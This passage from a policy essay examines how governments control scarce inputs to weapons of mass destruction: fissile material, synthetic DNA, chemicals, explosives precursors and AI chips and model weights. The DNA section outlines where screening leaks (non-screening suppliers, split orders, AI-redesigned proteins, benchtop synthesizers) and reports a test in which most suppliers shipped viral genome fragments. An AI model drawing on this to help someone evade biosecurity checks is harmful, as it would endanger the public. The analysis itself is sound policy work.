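Resolution 1540 requires states to impose a minimum level of control but sets no clear limit on how intrusive those controls can be. It does not mention privacy or human rights. It requires border controls and law enforcement to comply with national and international law, so states that have joined human rights treaties remain bound by them. But a government with few privacy laws could defend very broad monitoring of its citizens as part of its duty to "detect, deter, prevent and combat" smuggling.

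### Talks about artificial intelligence

No worldwide agreement yet obliges states to control what private persons do with AI. The closest governments have come is a non-binding statement from a ministerial meeting in Seoul in May 2024, signed by 27 countries and the European Union but not by China. It said AI could pose a severe risk by meaningfully helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. The signatories promised to work on identifying when a model could give such help.

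Two months earlier, leading Chinese and Western researchers had gone further at an unofficial dialogue in Beijing. They called for red lines, including one that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. They signed the statement as individuals, so it commits no government. Such meetings can still show officials, before their governments have to take a position, which limits experts on both sides would accept.

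In September 2026 the United States and China announced an official dialogue on AI. They share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists, because a group that used AI to start a pandemic would endanger both countries. But agreeing to talk does not require either government to pass a law or check what its companies release.

The UN has also opened several discussions. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance, but confined both to non-military uses. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the Security Council marked 25 years since the 11 September attacks with a meeting on terrorism, where officials expected briefings on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. Members planned to adopt their first statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over which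 groups to name and how to word the new passages on technology. Latvia called another debate for 24 November, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026), but its theme was how technology is changing armed conflict and peacemaking.

Binding duties exist only among smaller groups of states. The European Union's AI Act applies directly to companies. It requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that their models make chemical and biological weapons easier to obtain. A Council of Europe convention, opened for signature in 2024 to states inside and outside Europe, requires its members to address risks from their own AI and from that of private companies. Its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each member decides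 how to address the risks from companies.

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already applies to a weapon whatever tool its maker uses, so every state must punish anyone who develops a biological weapon with a chatbot's help and anyone who knowingly assists them. This duty takes effect only once there is a plot to punish, and it does not require a company to test its model before release or to refuse dangerous requests.

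The duties in paragraph 3 would apply earlier, but they fit AI badly. An AI model would count as related material only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covered it or a state put it on a control list. If governments added certain models to their lists, they would have to decide what it means to account for and secure a file that thousands of people may already have downloaded. UNODA reports that participants from government and industry at a forum in Manila in March 2026 singled out AI, biotechnology and semiconductors, and noted that such technologies also cross borders in intangible form, which leaves customs officers nothing physical to inspect. States could use the review due by December 2027 to settle whether AI belongs on the lists, though in 2022 they were still arguing over how to refer to new technologies.

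## Guarding nuclear material instead of watching citizens

Governments have held material for nuclear bombs for eighty years, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever obtained enough for one, mainly because governments guard it. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A group with neither cannot build one, however much it knows about bomb design, so the police don't need to monitor who studies the subject.

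### Why a bomb takes kilograms

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of these neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A larger lump has more volume for each unit of surface, so enough neutrons stay inside to keep the reaction growing. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, describes materials that can sustain such a reaction as essential to every type of nuclear explosive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, assumes that a bomb may take as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

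Small groups cannot make these quantities. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which is hard to separate from the rest because the two behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by only about 1 per cent per atom. States separate them with thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, which need special materials, steady power and skilled staff. Making plutonium takes a nuclear reactor and a plant where workers dissolve the used fuel behind thick shielding. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia partly in the hope of mining uranium there, never got beyond looking for ore.

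### How a group could get a bomb anyway

In that case a terrorist's nuclear material has to come from a state. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016) lists three routes: transfer by a government, theft (which Litwak calls leakage), and building a device from stolen material. Ignatieff also feared the first two. All three require a state to act or to be negligent.

Fear of retaliation is what keeps states from giving nuclear weapons to terrorists. Since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, American governments have said that they would hold any state that helps terrorists obtain nuclear weapons "fully accountable". Scientists are also getting better at tracing nuclear material to its source, which raises the chance that the victim would know whom to punish. But retaliation is less of a threat to a government that expects to be overthrown anyway. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Global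 Terrorism and Nuclear Proliferation after 9/11* cites a 2002 American intelligence estimate that Saddam Hussein might help terrorists attack the United States if he was desperate enough. The United States then invaded Iraq partly to prevent such a transfer, but the invasion created the conditions in which one was most likely.

The Elcano Royal Institute is more worried about leakage, because a threat of retaliation does not restrain a thief. Preventing theft depends on guards, locks and careful accounting. From 1991 the United States paid to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union and to move thousands of weapons scientists into civilian work. This was in its own interest, because Americans could have died if security there had failed. Russia has since ended the programme. Litwak also argues that threatening to punish governments for lax security can discourage them from cooperating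 on it. A government that expects blame for a stolen warhead, for example, has reason to hide the theft.

Experts disagree about how hard it would be to build a bomb from stolen material. Many think that terrorists with enough highly enriched uranium could make a crude one like the Hiroshima bomb, but the Elcano Royal Institute cites former weapons designer Stephen Younger, who wrote that this still takes the resources of a nation-state. If Younger is right, theft alone would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Governments cannot safely test his claim, so they have to treat the guards as the last barrier.

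### What the guards have to protect

*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, puts world stocks at the start of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, meaning plutonium already extracted from used fuel. By the IAEA's figures for how much material a bomb requires, this is enough for more than 100,000 bombs. Guards who protected 99.999 per cent of it could still lose 18 kilograms, enough for two bombs if it were plutonium. That standard is as strict as the near-perfect policing in Bostrom's argument, but it is far more achievable because the material sits in known buildings, whereas Bostrom's police would have to find a few thousand unknown people among eight billion.

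Plants cannot measure their stocks that precisely. In 2005 staff at the Thorp plant in north-west England discovered that liquid containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium had leaked into a sealed chamber, unnoticed for months. Nobody had stolen the plutonium, and it would have been hard to reach, but staff had not detected the loss from the accounts in time. Plants therefore also need fences and guards, because accounting can miss a theft.

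Other states can rarely check how well a country guards its nuclear material. Less than a tenth of the world's stock is under international inspection or monitoring, based on a sum of IPFM's figures. Almost all highly enriched uranium is outside these checks because most of it is in weapons programmes. States therefore rely mainly on one another's self-interest, which is stronger here than in many other fields because if a government loses enough plutonium for a bomb, that bomb may end up in its own capital.

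The IAEA's database of lost, stolen and smuggled radioactive material gives some idea of how often controls fail. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 359, or nearly 8 per cent, probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Only about 14 per cent of all incidents concerned nuclear material. The rest mostly involved items such as medical and industrial radiation sources or contaminated scrap metal. The IAEA (2025) linked three of the 147 incidents in 2024 to likely trafficking or malicious use. The total rose to 236 in 2025, but according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency, the IAEA attributed the increase to countries reporting older cases.

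Most traffickers have been amateurs or opportunists. BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) quotes the IAEA as saying that well-organised cases were rare and that none had occurred for almost a decade. This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because governments can report only the cases they have noticed and are willing to admit, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025.

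Most reported thefts of material happen during transport. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, and says the share during authorised transport rose to nearly 70 per cent in the past decade. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study of American strategy, nonetheless calls moving weapons and material to fewer sites one of the most effective ways to reduce theft. Each move exposes the material to theft during one journey, but it permanently reduces the number of sites thieves can target.

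Governments have made real progress in securing nuclear material. NTI, which publishes the Nuclear Security Index, found weapons-usable material in 32 countries in 2012, and the number has since fallen to 22. Leaders of about fifty countries met at four summits between 2010 and 2016 to speed up the work. The number of countries in the convention on protecting nuclear material more than tripled during those years, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), though the figure probably refers to the stronger, amended version. According to NTI (2026), 47 countries still have not ratified the amendment.

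In its latest index, published in September 2026, NTI found that security conditions had worsened sharply in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. SBS's *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026), a South Korean news report on the index, puts the American score at 66 out of 100, down from 76, and the Russian score at 47, down seven points. North Korea came last with 25. Russia had suspended cooperation with other countries and produced about four more tonnes of material since 2023, enough for over 300 weapons.

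The United States' score fell more than any other in the index's history, mostly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, lost independence. But the Department of Energy guards most of the country's weapons material, so the lower score does not mean that warheads have become easier to steal. NTI also relies on public information, which is a better guide to the rules a government has adopted than to how well guards follow them.

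### The plan to own the dangerous part

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior official at the US State Department, asked a board of consultants how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity authority, led the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas. The board's Acheson–Lilienthal report concluded that inspection alone would fail.

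The board reasoned that a country making fuel for power stations goes through most of the steps needed to make a bomb. If each nation owned its own plants and merely promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to judge the owners' intentions at every mine and factory, and search for hidden ones too. Each government would also suspect its rivals of preparing to break the promise, and would build more plants to keep up.

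The board proposed instead that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own or control uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium production. Nations and private companies could do safer work under licence, such as medical research. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have the plants on theirs. Only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so an inspector who found anyone else running one would have proof of a violation without having to establish the plant's purpose.

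Guarding nuclear material is even better suited to small groups than to states. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to keep plutonium at home, so police who find it don't need evidence of what the owner thinks, says or reads. National laws now work this way, as Resolution 1540 requires.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added swift punishments for violators and barred any state from vetoing them. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and would not give up its veto or let a foreign body own a vital part of its economy. It was also working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. In December 1946 a UN commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan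 could not work without Soviet consent.

The board also made technical mistakes. It hoped governments could control uranium at the mine, but ore turned out to be common. It thought plants could make plutonium useless for bombs by mixing in other forms of the element, but weapons designers later found ways around this. An authority that owned the enrichment and plutonium plants would still have controlled the steps that small groups cannot perform.

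Governments later adopted roughly the system that the board had rejected, in which nations own the plants and the IAEA inspects them. Iraq ran a secret bomb programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, much as the board would have predicted. But only nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than many people in 1946 expected under inspection.

### Policing plutonium

In the early 1970s the nuclear industry planned to run power stations on plutonium. Reactors produce it in their fuel, and a "breeder" reactor can make more than it burns. Governments feared that uranium would run short, so they expected to separate thousands of tonnes of plutonium and ship it between factories and power stations. Alvarez (2021) calculates that losing 0.0003 per cent of the plutonium forecast by Glenn Seaborg, an American nuclear official, would have meant losing enough for a bomb like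 the one dropped on Nagasaki.

In "Policing Plutonium" (1975), Ayres asked how guarding so much plutonium would affect civil liberties. He expected companies and the government to investigate the private lives of many workers. Police would have a reason to infiltrate groups opposed to nuclear power, since a protester might become a saboteur. If enough plutonium for a bomb went missing, the authorities would feel entitled to search homes across the country without warrants, and courts would find it hard to refuse them.

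The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the British government, reached similar conclusions in 1976. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, was a nuclear physicist who was not hostile to the industry. In the Flowers report, the commission considered it credible that an illegal group could build a crude bomb. It was less worried about the security measures of the time than about surveillance growing gradually as plutonium spread. A serious incident might then convince the public that far harsher measures were needed, when the country already depended on plutonium for electricity and could no longer give it up. The commission wanted the government to weigh this before committing itself to plutonium.

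A West German scandal soon gave these fears some support. The domestic intelligence service had bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a manager at a company working on a breeder reactor, because it suspected him of links to terrorists. The suspicion was unfounded, but he had already lost his job when *Der Spiegel* revealed the bugging in 1977.

The large plutonium economy never developed. Uranium stayed cheap and breeder reactors proved expensive. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a civilian programme that the United States and Canada had helped, and in 1977 President Carter stopped American companies from separating plutonium from used power-station fuel.

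Several countries carried on, and they offer a partial test of what Ayres and Flowers predicted. Britain now has about 117 tonnes of plutonium that it classes as civilian, and France has nearly 100 tonnes. Both countries vet nuclear workers and use armed guards, yet neither has become a police state. So far, the predictions have proved right for nuclear workers but mostly wrong for other citizens. But the event Ayres and Flowers feared most, the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb, has not happened, so nobody knows how those governments would react. Two decades after Ayres and Flowers, Barnaby (1997) still warned in *Nuclear Legacy* that fuel containing plutonium would need extremely tight security against theft.

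In May 2025 the American government ended a programme to dilute and bury surplus weapons plutonium and offered the material to industry instead. That October, Russia formally left its agreement with the United States on disposing of such plutonium.

### Watching the people with access

Even good material control involves watching some people, because guards cannot keep out people authorized to be inside. NTI (2026) reports that insiders played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium over several months. He removed so little at a time that the losses looked like normal waste. Police caught him only by chance, while arresting his acquaintances for an unrelated theft.

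Personnel vetting lies between guarding material and watching the public. The employer or the state closely checks a limited group of people as a condition of letting them handle the material. NTI recommends that staff undergo drug tests, background checks and psychological assessments, ideally at least every two years. Under its recommendations, staff would also have to report colleagues who behave suspiciously, and nobody would work alone or out of sight of cameras in the most sensitive areas.

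This vetting is intrusive, but it differs from mass surveillance because the worker knows about it, agrees to it and can end it by taking another job. It also covers few people. If, for illustration, half a million people worldwide had access to weapons-usable material, vetting them all would mean watching one person in 16,000. Traube's case shows how vetting can extend to people who never agreed to it, because an intelligence service that suspects an employee will also want to know about his friends.

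Vetting also misses people. Smirnov wanted money, so a check for extremist views would not have stopped him. In 2014, somebody sabotaged a reactor at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium, causing about €30 million of damage. Investigators spent seven years on the case and concluded that an insider was responsible, but they never had enough evidence to charge anyone. Two-person rules and cameras deal with this problem better than background checks, because they limit what even a trusted employee can do unseen. They also monitor only what happens in one room, not the rest of the worker's life.

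Many governments have not adopted even the simpler measures. NTI found that only 26 of 50 countries and areas with nuclear plants or weapons-usable material require employees to report suspicious behaviour. Only 12 require yearly checks of computer security, although computers store the records of material and run the cameras and alarms. A hacker who controlled these computers could have many of an insider's advantages without being vetted.

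### What made this choke point work

A choke point is a scarce input that a dangerous activity requires and that few suppliers make or sell. Nuclear material fits this description unusually well for four reasons.

Weapons-usable nuclear material is scarce because it barely exists in nature and is hard to make. Uranium ore is plentiful, but a thief with a truckload of it would still need a centrifuge plant to make a bomb. Bostrom's "easy nukes" world is dangerous because people there could build a bomb without this step.

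Four countries (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) make or are thought able to make new nuclear material for weapons, and a handful of others separate civilian plutonium. Because there are so few producers, governments can negotiate with them directly. But the means to make such material have spread before, when A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

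Nuclear plants are easier to detect than nuclear material. Reactors and plutonium plants are large and release heat or gases that other states can sometimes detect, though a centrifuge hall can be hidden underground. Instruments can pick up plutonium's radiation at close range, but highly enriched uranium gives off so little that a smuggler can hide it behind lead. A month after the attacks of 11 September, a CIA source claimed that Al Qaeda had smuggled a Russian nuclear weapon into New York, and emergency teams reportedly searched the city with mobile radiation detectors. The claim was false. The search could not have ruled out a well-shielded weapon, but it spared the authorities from having to question millions of New Yorkers.

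Finally, ordinary people have no use for the material. Hospitals and factories do use other radioactive substances, for example to treat cancer or inspect welds, and a terrorist could scatter these with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". Litwak concludes that controls can't eliminate this threat because these substances are in use throughout society. But a dirty bomb would mostly cause fear and an expensive clean-up rather than mass death.

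Civilian need is the condition governments can most easily change. Operators have converted many research reactors from highly enriched uranium to fuel that is useless for bombs, which is one reason fewer countries now hold highly enriched uranium. Selling surplus plutonium as reactor fuel would have the opposite effect. More companies would have a lawful reason to own plutonium, more of it would travel by road, and more workers would have to be vetted.

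## Screening orders for synthetic DNA and dangerous chemicals

Synthetic DNA and industrial chemicals are harder to control than plutonium because laboratories, factories and farms buy them every day for legitimate uses. Governments cannot restrict them as tightly, so they rely on sellers to pick out the few orders that look dangerous.

Synthetic DNA is DNA that a company builds from a sequence stored on a computer. Researchers use it to develop vaccines, produce insulin and engineer yeast that makes food ingredients, but the same method can produce the genes of dangerous viruses. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that genetic material that cost scientists $300,000 in 2002 now costs less than $1,000.

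IFP and its partners compared more than 200 points at which somebody could interrupt a biological attack, and judged DNA orders the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA. An order also shows what the customer intends to make, unlike an order for pipettes, which shows only who is buying. About 200 companies sell gene-length pieces, and roughly 70 per cent of them are in the United States, China and the European Union. There are many more suppliers to control than there are for plutonium, but governments could still regulate them.

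### From order to delivery

When a customer orders a DNA sequence from a supplier, software compares it with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing of concern. A match does not prove bad intent, or even danger, because harmless microbes share many genes with their dangerous relatives. Berman (2026) notes in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that stricter settings catch more risky orders but also flag more innocent ones, so an employee has to review the matches.

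The supplier then checks whether the customer's institution exists, whether the customer works there and whether the sequence fits the work. Larry Wayne Harris, who ordered plague bacteria on the stationery of an invented laboratory, would probably have failed this check. Finally, the supplier ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. Comparing sequences costs almost nothing because free software exists. Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study that put the cost of a human reviewer at $14.04 per customer, against $1.18 with help from AI.

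Companies developed these checks largely by themselves. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private firms built the first screening software in the mid-2000s, after scientists had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. In 2006 a journalist at the *Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA sent to a private address. The American government issued its first guidance in 2010, and compliance was voluntary. By then, leading suppliers had formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers.

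Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system". In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he explains that screening delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, which may then go to a competitor that does not screen. That competitor saves money by adding to a risk that everyone shares. This is why some companies are asking governments to regulate them.

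### Where screening leaks

The simplest gap is a supplier that does not screen. A supplier that does screen may see only part of what a customer is assembling and fail to recognise the whole. Researchers are developing software that considers orders together, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as at an early stage. Software can also fail to recognise a sequence that resembles nothing in its database. A 2025 study in *Science* found that screening programs missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned, and developers then updated the programs to catch most of them.

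Benchtop synthesizers make short pieces of DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the customer doesn't have to order them from a supplier. This saves scientists a long wait for deliveries, especially in places far from the main suppliers. In July 2026 DNA Script, which makes such machines, announced distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, could not find anyone who works full-time on securing these machines. They also concede that, because of technical advances, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, and that they may one day have to give screening a lower priority.

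Estimates of how much of the market screens depend on whether one counts orders or companies. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, reports an expert estimate that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Berman likewise puts the consortium's 36 members at about 80 per cent of the world market. The best estimate is therefore that about four-fifths of orders pass through some screening, though both figures may simply reflect the size of the consortium. Zakaria and colleagues report that outsiders can identify screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, or about one in ten. Others may screen without announcing it, and the 700 appear to include many small firms. But the share of companies that screen matters more for security than the share of orders, because attackers can choose their supplier.

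A supplier's promise to screen doesn't show how well it screens. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which researchers posed as an organisation with no laboratory and ordered pieces of a dangerous virus's genome. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. IFP says that experts hotly debated the method, but that several unpublished studies support the general conclusion. Interviews are weaker evidence. *Screening State of Play* approached 56 suppliers and other organisations and received answers from 18, of which 15 were the consortium or its members, and the companies least likely to screen were probably also the least likely to talk.

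### Does every supplier have to screen?

Berman calls synthetic DNA a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's security depends on the least regulated country. IFP disagrees and compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it. In IFP's model, screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent, and coverage of 70 to 80 per cent gives meaningful protection.

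IFP's targets illustrate how much screening depends on reporting. IFP wants 80 per cent of companies to screen orders and 90 per cent of those tested to recognise dangerous sequences. If both targets were met and the two rates were independent, a buyer who picked a company at random would have a 72 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.9) of meeting effective screening. If a report led the police to him after his first flagged order, he would have a 28 per cent chance of success. If companies merely refused him and he could try three times, his chance would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.72³). Even with reporting, screening would fall far short of the near-perfect prevention that Bostrom's worst cases require, although a buyer who obtained the DNA would still need the laboratory skills that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

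The LoJack comparison also fails if buyers know which suppliers screen orders. IFP warns against publishing lists of those suppliers. The new American policy nonetheless creates a public list of approved suppliers, because honest researchers need to know where they may buy. Laws requiring every supplier in a country to screen would largely remove this conflict.

### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It replaced a 2024 framework that also made screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the old framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, whereas suppliers must now use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and NIST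 will test them. New benchtop synthesis machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy does not bind privately funded buyers or companies that serve only them. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science* magazine's coverage, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not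 require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money for so much work in so little time.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the law elsewhere. The comparison below adds the November policy.

| Place | Binding | Voluntary | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded life scientists must buy from approved suppliers, in stages until October 2027 | Screening of privately funded orders | Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 |
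| European Union | No EU-wide duty to screen | Industry and international standards | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | No duty to screen | Government guidance since October 2024 | The government has named mandatory screening a priority |
| China | No national screening policy | Large suppliers such as BGI say they follow the consortium's standards | No national proposal in Mehta and Hopkins's survey |

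The European proposal would cover every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. In the United States, S. 3741 would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

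States can influence one another's screening without a new treaty. American buyers account for perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a reason to meet American standards. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. Berman argues that the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 already oblige states to prevent the misuse of synthetic DNA, and that governments need only say so and agree on common standards. But most countries have no explicit screening rule.

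### Chemicals on three lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon. Its three lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check.

Schedule 1 covers substances with almost no peaceful use, including the nerve agents sarin and VX. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment. Members added the Novichok nerve agents after an attacker used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some civilian uses, such as an ink ingredient that can also be used to make mustard gas. Plants must declare these chemicals if they handle more than a yearly threshold, which ranges from one kilogram to one tonne depending on the chemical, and members may not trade them with countries outside the convention.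 Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare it.

These thresholds suit a treaty between states because an army needs tonnes of chemicals. A cult planning to attack a subway needs far less, so its purchases may never appear in any declaration. The laws that each member must pass, such as export licensing and bans on private possession, are more likely to affect it.

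The convention's clearest success is that by July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes, which left thieves much less to steal. Its effect on small groups is harder to judge. No such group has matched Aum's attack since the convention took effect in 1997, but nerve agents were already difficult to make. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq attacked people with chlorine, which is on none of the convention's schedules because water companies and factories everywhere depend on it.

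### Explosives at the shop counter

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, covers much more ordinary trade. It prohibits private individuals from buying, owning or using certain chemicals above set strengths, including some fertilisers and strong bleaches, unless their country offers a licence. Farmers and businesses may still buy them, but the seller must check the buyer's identity and trade and keep the record for 18 months. Other common products stay on open sale, but shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases of them within 24 hours. Businesses must also report large thefts.

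Individual cases show that such reports can work if the authorities act on them. In 2011 an American laboratory supplier and a freight company told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. Agents found bomb-making materials and a list of targets, and a jury convicted him in 2012. In July 2011 Anders Breivik killed eight people in Oslo with a fertiliser bomb. Months earlier, customs officers had passed his name to Norway's security service because he had bought chemicals from a Polish company. The 22 July Commission, which investigated the attack, criticised the service for not following up.

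Evidence on whole populations is much weaker. Britain restricted bomb ingredients in Northern Ireland in the early 1970s, but the IRA found substitutes and later built very large bombs. The first EU-wide rules applied from 2014, yet terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, which is partly why the EU tightened the rules. Nobody can say how many attacks the rules prevented, because plotters who give up seldom tell anyone. Imperfect controls on explosives ingredients are still worth having, since even the worst of these bombs fell far short of catastrophic weapons.

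### What the checks reveal about ordinary customers

A DNA supplier learns its customer's name, employer, address and roughly what the customer is working on. American policy requires the supplier to keep screening records and customer correspondence for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. That is more than five times as long as European sellers must keep records on explosives ingredients. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. A sequence can also reveal unpublished research or a trade secret, which is one reason some laboratories want encrypted screening.

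This is a real burden, but few people bear it. If, for illustration, two million people order synthetic DNA, the checks affect one person in 4,000 worldwide. Customers know about the checks, and each check concerns one purchase. A government that monitored everybody's messages for signs of a plot would also learn about their illnesses, friendships and politics. However, it might notice a plotter who never ordered anything suspicious.

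Under the European rules on explosives, most private individuals lose access to a few products but keep their privacy. The rules' vaguest part is the duty to report suspicious purchases, because it relies on the judgement of shop staff, who may be quicker to suspect a customer with a foreign name.

Closing the remaining gaps tends to make the checks more intrusive. When a benchtop machine needs permission for each job, the check moves from the supplier to the laboratory and covers the scientist's daily work. Monrad and colleagues want to combine warning signs from several parts of the biological supply chain and pass them to the police. This could catch a plotter whose individual purchases look harmless, but it would also reveal much more about innocent researchers. AI checks make wider screening more tempting, because at about a dollar a customer, cost is no longer a reason to limit them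 to risky orders.

Controlling a material therefore intrudes on more people's privacy when more people need it. Almost nobody needs plutonium, a small minority orders DNA, and large numbers of farmers buy fertiliser. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, where the ingredients are glass and batteries, a government that checked every buyer would monitor the whole population.

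## Controlling AI chips, model weights and access to models

A few companies make the most capable AI models, and they need very large numbers of specialised chips to do so. Governments could therefore try to keep dangerous models from small groups by restricting the chips, the files that hold the finished models, or the accounts through which people use them.

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of calculations it takes. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. One H100 working at full speed would need more than 600 years to do that many. Training sets the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. Most leading American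 AI companies keep the weights to themselves and let customers use the model over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a server with eight H100s. A developer has to train a model only once, and copies cost almost nothing, whereas each nuclear bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium. A shortage of chips can therefore stop a cult from training its own model but will do little to stop it from running a copy of someone else's.

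### Treating chips like uranium

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states control AI much as they control nuclear material. They expect powerful states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's AI project that looks dangerous. They argue that terrorists are less predictable, so states should limit what terrorists can do instead of trying to influence their aims.

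Hendrycks and colleagues propose a nonproliferation plan with three parts. Governments would track every advanced chip through licences, inspections and cameras in data centres. AI companies would guard their model weights against thieves and disloyal staff. They would also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who want access to sensitive functions. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect any of these measures to be perfect, and rely on each to catch some of what the others miss.

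Hendrycks and colleagues claim that rival states share an interest in these controls, because no government gains when terrorists obtain the means to kill many people. They point out that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation, and later paid to secure Russian stockpiles. They hope that if the United States treated advanced chips like fissile material, China might do the same.

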